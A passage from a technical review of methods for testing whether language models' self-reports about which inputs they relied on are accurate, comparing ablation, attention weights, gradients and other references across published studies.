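Sun and colleagues also calculated comprehensiveness for two of the models on two of the datasets, with one and with two conflicting passages. Integrated gradients scored higher than MechLight in seven of these eight comparisons, although MechLight was better at identifying both the source and the answer word. Last-layer attention, the worst method for finding the answer word, had the highest comprehensiveness in three of the eight.

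Ablation also came first in only three, so comprehensiveness does not always favour it. The larger problem is that a ranking can score well when the test removes its top tokens without identifying the source of the answer, because removing an instruction or part of the question can damage an answer as much as removing the passage that supplied it.

### How far the results extend

The largest of the five models has about 7 billion parameters, and GPT2-XL dates from 2019. Sun and colleagues expect that larger models and models trained to follow instructions may use passages differently. Larger models might also use more heads to copy a name, which would make a single head's attention map less complete.

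The comparison favoured some methods over others. Ablation put padding tokens in the middle of texts, where they rarely occur, so it is open to the usual objection about unnatural inputs, which may help explain its unstable results. Integrated gradients used ten steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, and a padding baseline, which often did poorly in the shortcut tests on BERT. Sun and colleagues did not include the gradient norm, which did best in those tests, so their results are evidence against one version of integrated gradients rather than against gradients in general.

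The attention result is similarly narrow because it concerns one head in the last layer. MechLight also displays one head's attention weights and did far better, so the choice of head seems to matter a great deal. But MechLight's method of choosing a head requires both competing answers in advance. It selects a head that favours the passage's answer when the model answers from the passage, and one that favours the remembered answer when the model answers from memory. Some of its success at telling the two sources apart may come from this choice. A user who asks an open question may not know the rival answer.

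The answers are also a little less certain than the design suggests. Sun and colleagues say they dropped passages that reveal the remembered answer, but the example they print describes Newport County as "based in Newport, Wales", and the question also contains the word "Newport". A model that answered "Newport" could have copied it from either place, so a case like this does not show that the answer came from memory.

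Even when the model answers "Ankara", the test shows only where the name came from. To connect the question to the right sentence, the model may also have needed the club's name or the word "headquarters". Sun and colleagues examined 50 cases from each dataset in which the model copied the answer but a method left it out of the top five tokens. In about half of the ConflictQA cases, the top tokens included names or descriptions near the answer. Words from the question received high scores in about half of the World Capital and ConflictQA cases. The test counts all of these cases as failures, but the model may have needed some of those words.

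Finally, the method works only when the passage and the model's memory disagree. It provides no known answer for the original Darwin question, where both lead to "Charles Darwin". In the cases it does cover, the passage supplied the name and the model would have answered differently without it. A self-report that names the passage is then true in both senses, so the test cannot settle which sense should count when a report is true in only one.

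## What studies of models' self-reports have used as a reference

Several groups have scored self-reports by ablation, as Zhou and colleagues did with their "RELIED ON" lines. Ablation requires only the model's answers, so it works on commercial chatbots whose attention weights and gradients outsiders cannot see. But the groups differ in what they asked the model, what they removed and how they measured the effect, and these choices can determine whether a report counts as right.

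### Word scores from ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and give every word an importance score from −1 to 1. They used one prompt that had ChatGPT score the words before classifying the sentence and another that had it classify first. They used leave-one-out and LIME as references for the word scores.

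The researchers could not see ChatGPT's token probabilities, so they measured the effect of each removal using the confidence it gave in its answers. ChatGPT usually gave round numbers and often repeated the same number after a word was removed. For a sentence calling a film one of the greatest family adventure movies ever, it gave 0.90. It still gave 0.80 when only "One of the , movies" was left. Leave-one-out scores were therefore exactly 0 for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT scored the words first, and for 54.5% when it classified first. The average sentence had 18.2 words, so only about three words per sentence had a nonzero score when ChatGPT scored the words first.

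A ranking made up mostly of ties is a poor reference. Huang and colleagues tested how well each set of scores ranked words by the effect of removing them one at a time. Leave-one-out scores are those effects, so their correlation with the reference should have been 1. It was 0.00 with one prompt and −0.02 with the other, because the researchers broke the many ties at random. The correlations for ChatGPT's own scores were −0.03 and −0.01, which is no evidence against those scores, since the reference's correlation with itself was also near zero.

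Removing several words at once gave a clearer signal. When ChatGPT scored the words before classifying, its scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, against 0.17 for LIME and 0.15 for leave-one-out. When it classified first, ChatGPT and LIME both got 0.27 and leave-one-out got 0.20. The three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. A researcher who treated LIME's ranking as the truth would have marked ChatGPT's reports wrong, although they did as well as LIME on comprehensiveness.

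It is also doubtful that ChatGPT's scores described its own processing. The prompt defined −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive, so ChatGPT could give "superbly" a high score just from knowing what the word means. When the researchers included example reviews with scores, ChatGPT tended to copy the scores. If "the" had a score of 0.163 in an example, it was likely to get the same score in the new review.

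With an open model, the researchers could have measured changes in the answer's log probability, which are rarely tied, and used gradients as a second reference.

### Redacting the words a model named

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested self-reports without using confidence scores. They asked models to list the most important words in a text, defined as those without which the task would be impossible. They then replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and, in a new conversation, asked the model to do the task again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The report passed if the model could no longer do the task. The question suits the reference well here because both concern what the model can do without the words.

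The results depended on the model and the task. Llama-2-70B did well on simple artificial stories and on judging whether one text follows from another, but not on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a tenth of Llama's size, did far better on film reviews than any other model.

The test scores the list as a whole, which favours long lists. Suppose a review calls a film "superb", "moving" and "unforgettable". A model that names only "superb" fails because the other two words still reveal the sentiment, even if "superb" was the only word that affected its answer. A model that names all three passes, even if two had no effect. Attention weights or gradients might have distinguished the three words, while leave-one-out would probably have given each a score near 0.

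A model can also pass such a test without knowing anything about itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that if a model imitates people well enough when classifying a text and when explaining the classification, its explanation will match its classification. They also compared prompts that asked what "you" would need with prompts that asked what "a human" would need, and the difference hardly affected the results for Llama-2-70B.

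### Asking what removal would do

A more direct approach is to ask the model to predict the result of the ablation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, choosing the letter at random. They asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Then they removed the hint and ran the model again.

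In one study, researchers chose cases so that ablation would change Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time, but the model predicted a change only 0.4% of the time. They then trained a copy of Qwen on the results of such ablations and had it explain the unchanged original. The F1 score for predicting whether the answer would change rose from 53.2 to 73.4 out of 100.

The starting F1 score is hard to believe. It averages one score for "changed" and one for "unchanged", so a model that says "changed" 0.4% of the time cannot get above about 34 on an evenly split test set. The share of cases in which the model got both parts of the prediction right rose from 30.2% to 62.7%, and this stricter measure is safer evidence that training helped.

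Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, so they trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict each other's answers as well as their own:

| Trained explainer | F1 on Qwen's answers | F1 on Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama | 52.4 | 58.2 |

Each explainer predicted its own model's answers better than the other model's. This is some evidence that an explainer has an advantage on its own model, because if Qwen's answers were just easier to predict, the Llama explainer should have done better on them too. But the Qwen explainer predicted Llama's answers slightly better than the Llama explainer did, so an explainer can score well on a test like this without access to the workings of the model it is predicting.

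Training on ablation results teaches a model to report an input as important only if the input was necessary for its answer. If a model copied from a hint it did not need, training on attention weights might instead teach it to report the hint as important.

### Supplying what was missing

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, reversed the usual ablation by adding an input instead of removing one. They tested ten models that read both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. It gave an answer and predicted what its answer would be if it had the other input. The researchers then supplied that input. The table gives medians across the models and both choices of missing input.

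| Task | The two inputs | Model predicted a different answer | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a film's genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Finding the maximum flow in a network | The same problem as text and as an image | 0% | 34.4% |
| Answering questions about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Classifying functions as even, odd or neither | The same function as text and as an image | 0% | 7.4% |

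In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the models predicted. No answers changed in the other two.

This comparison probably makes the models' self-reports look less accurate than they are. A model has no information about a poster it hasn't been shown. Even if it predicts that its answer will change, its current answer may still be its best prediction of the new one, and the test counts that as a prediction of no change. The rule for film genres is also strict, since adding a single genre counts as a new answer, although a looser rule only lowered the median from 70.1% to 62.9%.

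The models in the same study also had to state whether their input was enough to settle the answer, a question that avoids the problem of guessing. On film genres, the median share of inputs they called insufficient was 11.6%, and these warnings covered only 13.9% of the answers that later changed. When the models gave a warning, the answer usually changed. So they do seem to have overestimated how much they could tell from one input.

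The wording of the question had a large effect. The original prompt included a remark that models could repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this remark for two of the models, the median share of predicted changes on film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Real changes still outnumbered predicted ones in most of the reworded tests.

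Asking for a report can also change the answer that the report is meant to explain. Javadov and colleagues found that some answers changed when they asked for a self-report, even with the same inputs. In the earlier study, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 85% or 88% when it also had to score the words. A fair test therefore has to run the ablation with the same prompt that produced the report. Javadov and colleagues ran this check on the open models, and the gap remained.

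### When two references disagree about a report

Javadov and colleagues gave the models both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported alone, which is closer to a report of focus than a prediction about an unseen poster is. Going by the models' replies on film genres, only the text was enough in 48.8% of cases and both inputs were needed in 14.3%. When the researchers ran each input separately, the figures were 25.5% and 38.0%.

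The driving questions had a second reference, because human annotators had marked which camera view contained the evidence for each answer. Suppose the evidence is in the first set of views and the model names that set, but it gives the same answer from the second set alone. Ablation then shows that either set would have been enough, so the model's report is right according to the annotation but wrong according to ablation.

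This conflict was common. Either set was enough in 59.3% of cases, but the models' replies implied this in only 41.3%. The reports also matched the annotations better than the ablation results did. When a report singled out one set, it was the annotated one 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when ablation did.

The same reports looked considerably better by one reference than by the other, though Javadov and colleagues had only 55 driving questions. This difference does not make the annotations the better reference because, as they acknowledge, a report can name the annotated set even if the answer did not depend on it.

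### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Free-text explanations are harder to score because they don't come as a list of words. In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure for them called CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributed to the model's answer and how much it contributed to the model's explanation of that answer. The score is the similarity between the two sets of contributions.

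CC-SHAP takes more than four minutes per example, and its developers tested it on only about 100 examples. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced the Shapley values with two faster methods, LIME and a version of integrated gradients. This let them compare over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions with 428,000 explanations. Two Llama models produced the answers and explanations. The main score was the Spearman correlation between the input tokens' importance rankings for the answer and for the explanation.

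A high score means that the same words influenced the answer and the explanation, but it does not mean that the explanation is true. The method never checks what the explanation claims. The Darwin example shows the problem, with invented contributions for three words:

| Text the model wrote | "Darwin" | "published" | "1859" | Correlation with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "Charles Darwin" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
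| Explanation: "The date settled it" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Explanation: "The name settled it, not 1859" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first explanation gets a perfect score even though it is false according to the answer's contributions, while the second is true but gets a negative score, because the model has to draw on "1859" to mention it. Measurement errors can also raise the score. If a method always overstates the contribution of words near the end of the prompt, it will do so for both the answer and the explanation, and the two will look more consistent than they are.

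The choice of attribution method made a large difference. On common-sense questions, the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues also used each method to rank five explanations of the same answer from most to least consistent. The two methods gave the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Both figures are what random rankings would give, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

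Admoni and colleagues then trained models to prefer explanations that scored well. Training with LIME raised the average LIME score on common-sense questions from 0.18 to 0.21, and the improvement carried over to other sets of questions. But training with either LIME or integrated gradients mostly did not improve scores on the other measure, which would be surprising if the models had simply become more truthful about what they used.

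According to Javadov and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank think that tests based on a model's outputs, including ablation tests, also measure consistency rather than faithfulness. But an ablation test at least checks a claim in the model's self-report, such as the claim that the answer would change without the hint.

### States that researchers put there

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice of measurement by giving the model something specific to report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as 100 imaginary characters would. One character, Macbeth, chose between flats that differed in features such as ceiling height and natural light. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher total:

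total = sum over features of (weight × value of the feature)

The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each feature.

The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights that the models had learned, rather than assuming that these matched the intended weights. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights that the models reported correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Without the training on choices, the reports had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats does not explain the result.

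Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They found that this training also improved reports about preferences the models already had. They leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices might also have taught the models to give matching descriptions of themselves without drawing on whatever produces the choices.

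These reports are about a general preference, whereas a report of focus is about one answer. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for ceiling height and 30 for natural light, and one flat is better than the other by 0.1 on ceiling height and by 0.9 on light. Ceiling height adds 80 × 0.1 = 8 to the difference between the flats' scores, and light adds 30 × 0.9 = 27. "I care most about ceiling height" is true of Macbeth in general, but light contributed more to this choice. Because the score is a weighted sum, the weights are the gradients, and 8 and 27 are the integrated gradients with the other flat as the baseline. The study tested whether models could report the weights, so it does not show whether they could report what decided a particular choice.

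Ferrara altered internal activations directly. Across eight open models, the models' reports of whether anything had changed were no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection). A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could detect the change, so the information was present inside the models but did not reach their reports.

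This is good evidence that models can fail to report a measurable internal state, but weaker evidence about their reports of what they focused on. An artificial disturbance may be unlike anything a model learned to describe in training, whereas training texts contain many examples of people explaining which part of a passage supports an answer. A model might therefore fail Ferrara's test and still name the right sentence in the Darwin passage.

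### Attention weights as feedback

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) instead used attention weights to help models improve their explanations. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. It then received a list of five important words from the question and rewrote the explanation, three times in all. The list came from attention weights, from integrated gradients, or from the model itself.

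To score the explanations, Wang and Atanasova inserted a random adjective or adverb into the question. If the new word changed the model's answer, the explanation had to mention it:

unfaithfulness = explanations that omit the new word ÷ cases in which the new word changed the answer

The reference is therefore a form of ablation that adds a word instead of removing one. The table gives averages for four models and three sets of questions.

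| Feedback | Unfaithfulness after three rewrites |
|---|---|
| None (original explanation) | 54.81% |
| The model's own written critique | 47.58% |
| Five words chosen by the model | 37.23% |
| Five words chosen by integrated gradients | 36.30% |
| Five words chosen by attention weights | 36.02% |

Swapping attention for integrated gradients made a difference of only 0.28 percentage points. Attention did better in eight of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and integrated gradients in the other four.

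These results do not establish that attention and integrated gradients agree, or that both are accurate. Many of the questions are only two sentences long, so a list of five words covers much of the text and may well include the new word by chance. The explanations also grew longer with each rewrite, and a longer explanation is more likely to mention the word. The main comparison lacks a baseline of five random words, which would show how much of the improvement came from these effects. Any explanation that contains the new word also passes the test, even one that describes the word as irrelevant.

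The model's own list did almost as well as the other two. Wang and Atanasova take this as a sign that models can identify the important parts of their input. But they measured how useful the lists were for rewriting explanations and did not compare the model's list with the attention weights.

None of these studies scores self-reports directly against attention weights, so they provide no direct evidence of how often a model gives a large share of its attention to a word it claims to have focused on.

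## Which measurement suits which kind of report

Ablation is a convenient reference for checking a model's self-reports, but it may not measure what the model is reporting. One could argue instead for using attention weights, requiring several measurements to agree, or accepting only cases in which the experimenter controlled what the model used.

### Ablation as the reference

"I relied on the passage" is most naturally a claim about what would have happened without the passage, and ablation tests this by removing it. Users often need to know this too. In the task that Zhou and colleagues set, the user sees only the answer and the line listing what influenced it, not the model's reasoning. If a listed source turns out to be wrong, the user has to decide whether the answer still stands, which depends partly on whether the model would have given it without that source.

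Some explanations describe a general policy and name no part of the input. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma by citing a principle of not taking active measures. The paper tests such explanations by whether they help other models predict what the first model does. Explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This method also tests behaviour, so it belongs with ablation.

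The main objection to using ablation as a reference is that "rely" has a second ordinary sense. Someone who copies Darwin's name from a page has used the page, even if she would have remembered the name without it. Ablation marks her report that she relied on the page as false, because removing the page wouldn't change her answer. It can also make each of two sentences look unused when both contain the same fact. Ablation can still serve as a reference, but only for reports in which "relied on" means that the answer would have been different without the text.

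### Attention weights as the reference

If a model reports that it focused on a sentence, its attention is the obvious thing to check. The weights come from the run that produced the answer, so the researcher doesn't have to alter the input or guess how the model would behave on a strange text. Normandale and colleagues chose attention for their proposed test largely because researchers can inspect it and intervene on it. Attention weights could also vindicate the person who copied Darwin's name, or a model that did the same.

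A text can draw a lot of attention and have no effect on what a model does. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of message into a model's input and compared the attention each one drew with its effect on behaviour. A message with scrambled words drew the most attention but had no effect, while the only message that changed the model's behaviour drew less. Attention seemed to follow how unusual the words were. The researchers averaged the weights over all the heads in one layer, so they could have missed a head that mattered. Still, if the model reported "I focused on the scrambled message", the report would be true by this measure but wouldn't help anyone understand why the behaviour changed.

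### What attention means in attention schema theory

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* notes that the word "attention" has many definitions within and across these fields. Whether attention weights could serve as the reference for attention schema theory therefore depends on what Graziano means by "attention".

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, write that attending to something means that its representation wins a competition in the brain. The winning representation's signal grows stronger and becomes more likely to influence decisions, movement and memory. Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory: A Foundation for Engineering Artificial Consciousness*, mostly avoids the word "attention" and writes of "enhanced processing" of some signals at the expense of others. In his example, a person who attends to an apple processes it more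 deeply and is more likely to remember it, which affects what they do whether or not they reach for it.

Attention weights fit the competition that Graziano and Webb describe fairly well, because softmax makes positions compete for a fixed total. However, their competition happens at every stage of processing, starting in the eye, while a weight records the result in one head of one layer. The strength of the signal also depends on the value vector. An attention sink gets the largest weight in many heads but passes on almost nothing, so it would not count as attended in Graziano's sense.

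Causal influence roughly matches the consequences of attention in this definition. Attention makes influence more likely but does not guarantee that the attended thing changes the next action. A model might attend to the Darwin sentence and give the same answer it would have given without it, yet use the sentence later when the user asks a follow-up question. An ablation that measures only the first answer would miss this later use. Influence is also possible without attention, since Graziano and Webb say only that attended stimuli have much more influence than unattended ones.

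*Attention: a descriptive taxonomy* separates accounts of attention based on competition from those based on selection for action, where "action" includes mental events. Attention weights are closer to the first and ablation is closer to the second. Graziano's texts include both, so neither measurement alone matches his concept. Changing the selection and observing the consequences would match it better, for instance by reducing the weight that every head gives to a passage and measuring the effect on the answer and on later replies. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses this kind of design, redistributing 16% to 24% of the attention in small language models and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

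Graziano's own experiments on transformers use attention scores, the simpler measure. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) define attention in both brains and transformers as selecting some features to have more influence on later processing and behaviour. But they measured it with the scores from three of the six heads in a network that classified photographs. They then trained other networks to tell real patterns of scores from scrambled ones. These judging networks were 80.87% accurate when both they and the recorded network had an attention schema, meaning that they had also learned to predict their own attention, and 52.78% accurate when neither had one. The scores alone do not show whether the parts of a photograph that received the most attention affected its classification.

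Most of the improvement came from giving the recorded network a schema. Accuracy was 70.61% when only that network had one and 54.58% when only the judge did. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to model one's own attention makes it more regular. If so, training a chatbot to report its attention could change that attention. The networks with a schema could also switch some of their scores off, which may have made their patterns easier to recognise even if modelling attention did not make it more regular.

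The theory also implies that reports of attention should be rough. Graziano compares the attention schema to a cartoon sketch that leaves out the mechanism, and stresses that people report what is in the sketch, including its errors. A chatbot with a good attention schema might be able to report which passage it was attending to but not rank the tokens by weight. A test based on the theory should use questions about passages or sentences.

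### Requiring several measurements to agree

Attention weights, gradients and ablation have different weaknesses. A large attention weight on a sink token does not affect value zeroing, and saturation can reduce a gradient to zero even when deletion has an effect. If every measurement ranks the same sentence first, none of these flaws alone can explain the result, so the agreement is good evidence for a report that the model used that sentence.

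Requiring a report to pass all four tests is a poor standard, though. In the four-token example, S ranks first by attention and by the size of the effect of deletion, C by gradient, and B by value zeroing. No report that names one token could pass all four tests, even though a report could say something true about each of these three tokens. The requirement would also tend to keep only easy passages, where we learn least about the model from a correct report.

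### Accepting only known use

Ferrara avoids the dispute by imposing the change that the model has to report. The design includes sham runs, in which nothing changes, because a model that always reports a change would otherwise look perfect. The score compares the two kinds of run:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, the false-alarm rate is the same share for sham runs, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. If both rates are 0.9, d′ is 0. Ferrara also fine-tuned a model to make this kind of report, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The ordinary models therefore didn't fail because the test was too insensitive to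 detect success.

However, the test covers only changes made by the experimenter. The original Darwin question involved no such change, and its answer could come from the passage or from memory. For such cases, *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares the model's internal representations with and without the passage to detect signs that the model saw it in training. The paper does not claim to certify which source a particular answer used.

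Applied strictly, this view makes most reports untestable. It is more useful to calibrate other measurements on cases where we know what the model used. If value zeroing or deletion finds the right passage in those cases, that is a reason to trust it where the answer is unknown, to the extent that the passages are similar.

### Matching the question to the measurement

Changing the wording of a question can change what a model reports. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that judge whether two records describe the same thing. The models scored the importance of each feature and proposed edits that would reverse the judgement. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1, the edits often involved features other than the highest-scoring ones. Agreement between the scores and the edits was higher for Claude-4.6. Low agreement does not prove that either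 report is wrong, because changing the feature that contributed most does not always reverse the judgement.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses one influential word to build training examples for three kinds of report. For "I hate waking up early", the model learns to name "hate", to redact it, or to replace it with "love". This is sensible when one word determines the model's output, but it assumes that the same word is right for all three reports. The paper calls its examples "pseudo-ground truth" and states that fully faithful explanations are unavailable.

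The table gives the measurement that best fits each of three common questions.

| Question | What the question is about | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| What did you look at? | Where the heads took content from | Attention weights combined with value vectors, with sinks left out |
| What mattered? | Unclear until someone specifies a kind of change | Value zeroing for content supplied, gradients for sensitivity, deletion for what the output needed |
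| What would have changed your answer? | The answer to a different input | Removing or replacing text and running the model again |

"What mattered?" is the worst of these questions for a test, because almost any ranking could count as correct. "What would have changed your answer?" is clearer but still needs a limit on the changes allowed. Rewriting the user's question would change most answers, so a model that gave this answer would be right without revealing anything about how it used the passage.

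### One report, several verdicts

Token B shows how much depends on the wording. In the four-token example, it has an attention weight of 0.15 and supplies 0.60 of the total output of 0.95, but its gradient is 0. Suppose the model singles out B in its report:

| What the model reports | B's position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I looked at B the most" | Third by attention weight, or second without the sink | False |
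| "B supplied the most content" | First by value zeroing | True |
| "The output was most sensitive to small changes in B" | Joint last by gradient | False |
| "Deleting B would have lowered the output the most" | First by fall in output | True |

"B mattered most" could mean any of these, so it passes or fails depending on the researcher's choice.

Whether the report "Without B, I would have answered differently" is true depends on the strongest rival's logit as well as on B's effect. Deleting B lowers the logit for "Charles" from 0.95 to about 0.41. Suppose the strongest rival is "Alfred", its logit stays the same when B is deleted, and the program always picks the highest logit. If the logit for "Alfred" is 0.2, the answer is still "Charles" and the report is false. If it is 0.6, the answer becomes "Alfred" and the report is true.

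### A procedure for checking a report

The researcher should fix the question, the unit and the output before measuring anything, because someone who chooses them afterwards can usually find a measurement that agrees with the report. For example, the researcher could ask which sentence, if deleted, would most reduce the log probability of the whole answer.

The measurement must come from the run that produced the answer, not from a later one in which the model writes its report. As Admoni and colleagues point out, the input features behind an answer can differ from those behind its explanation. If a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may already contain the name "Darwin", so an ablation should make the model reason again from the start.

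Ablation needs at least two ways of removing text, such as deleting a sentence and replacing it with an unrelated one of the same length. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows that a single method can mislead, although it concerns parts of a network rather than words. The task was to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". Switching off one group of attention components in the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. In a simplified version of the computation, an adversarial masking scheme gave a similar result, 0.021, but another scheme left the probability at about 1.000. A researcher using only the second scheme would have concluded that the components were unnecessary.

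The researcher should also remove sentences in groups, in case several carry the same information. Javadov and colleagues ran models on each of two inputs alone and counted an input as decisive if it was the only one that reproduced the answer given with both.

Their rule lacks a run with neither input. If both inputs contained the statement that Darwin wrote the book, the model would give the same answer with either one alone, and the rule would count either as enough. But the model might not have needed either. For a longer text, the researcher can remove everything the report names, then keep only those parts, and finally remove the whole text.

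The next step is to calibrate the measurement on known-answer cases, which should contradict the model's memory and be about as long as the real passages. They should also appear in both orders, because Sun and colleagues found strong position biases in every method they tested. Some must be cases in which the model ignored the passage. Otherwise, a measurement that always points to the passage would seem perfect.

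A self-report should then be compared with a guess from the text alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show why with an experiment close to the Darwin case. In an earlier study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the model held the true and the false answer inside the network, and sorted these strengths into three classes. After seeing 30 examples, the models could partly predict the classes, which seemed to show that they could introspect on their beliefs.

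Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the same classes from the embeddings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers had no access to the layers where the model processes the conflict, and did not see the rest of the prompt. The table shows their accuracy:

| Model and answer | The model's own predictions | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
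| Llama 3-70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3-27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classes partly reflect how common the names are. The comparison favors the classifiers, which could learn from up to 450 examples. But in a second experiment, on labels derived from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, the classifiers had the same number of examples as the model and again matched or beat it. When Singh and colleagues made such labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

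To apply this to self-reports, a researcher can show a different model the passage, the question and the answer, ask it which sentence the first model relied on, and score both models' replies the same way. If the second model does as well as the first, the self-reports may still be accurate, but they are not evidence of self-knowledge. The entity resolution study contains a likely example. When the researchers asked a model how it had arrived at its importance scores, it described a rule that anyone with the two records could apply, giving positive scores to features that differed and negative scores to features that matched.

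Beating the guesses would not prove introspection either. Singh and colleagues also require that the report come from a representation of the model's own state, which accuracy alone cannot show. They tested models that seemed able to detect changes to their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also reported such changes when the only unusual thing was a prompt telling them to be obsessed with a topic. The models may have detected that something was odd without any information about its source.

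The researcher should state the result under each reference. Zhou and colleagues use two error rates for reports that either name a source or don't. The omission rate is the share of influential sources that the report leaves out, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential sources that it names. A model that always writes "none" has a false-attribution rate of 0% and an omission rate of 100%, so giving only one rate could make a model look much better than it is.

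In an invented example, a study might report that a model's self-reports named the right sentence in 80% of cases when judged by deletion and 60% when judged by attention combined with value vectors, while guesses from the text scored 75% and 65%. This would suggest that the self-reports had a small advantage over the guesses on deletion and none on attention. Stating only that "the reports were 80% accurate" would leave out the attention result and the guesses' scores.

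### Correcting for noise

Suppose a model gives every sentence an importance score, and these scores correlate at 0.40 with the measured effects of ablation. Noise may explain some of the gap between 0.40 and a perfect correlation, since repeating the ablation can give slightly different effects.

The correlation between two repetitions of a measurement is called its reliability. A reliability of 0.64 means that 64% of the variance in the measured effects is stable and 36% is random. The stable part then has √0.64 = 0.80 of the standard deviation of the whole. Random variation gives the report nothing to match, so it shrinks the correlation to 0.80 of what a noiseless measurement would show. Dividing by 0.80 reverses this:

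corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the report × reliability of the reference)

If the report is perfectly reliable, the result is 0.40 / √(1 × 0.64) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

A real report is probably less reliable than that. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can vary between runs on the same input, and warns against treating a single run as definitive. The researcher can measure the report's reliability by asking for it several times after the same answer. If the reliability is 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / (0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.56. The formula is for Pearson correlations and does not apply to Kendall's tau.

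The correction works for random error because random error differs between repetitions, which lowers the reliability. It doesn't work for systematic error, which is the same in each repetition. If an ablation method always exaggerates the effect of the last sentence, both repetitions will contain the same exaggeration, and the reliability can be close to 1 even though the measurement is wrong.

Correcting for unreliability does not help when the reference measures something other than what the report is about. An open model's attention weights are essentially identical each time it processes the same text, so their reliability is about 1. If a report about what the answer needed has a correlation of 0.40 with those weights, the corrected figure is still 0.40, and more repetitions will not raise it. With a less reliable reference, the correction can make matters worse. It might raise a correlation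 from 0.40 to 0.50 even if the whole correlation came from a bias that the report and the reference share, such as favouring the last sentence.
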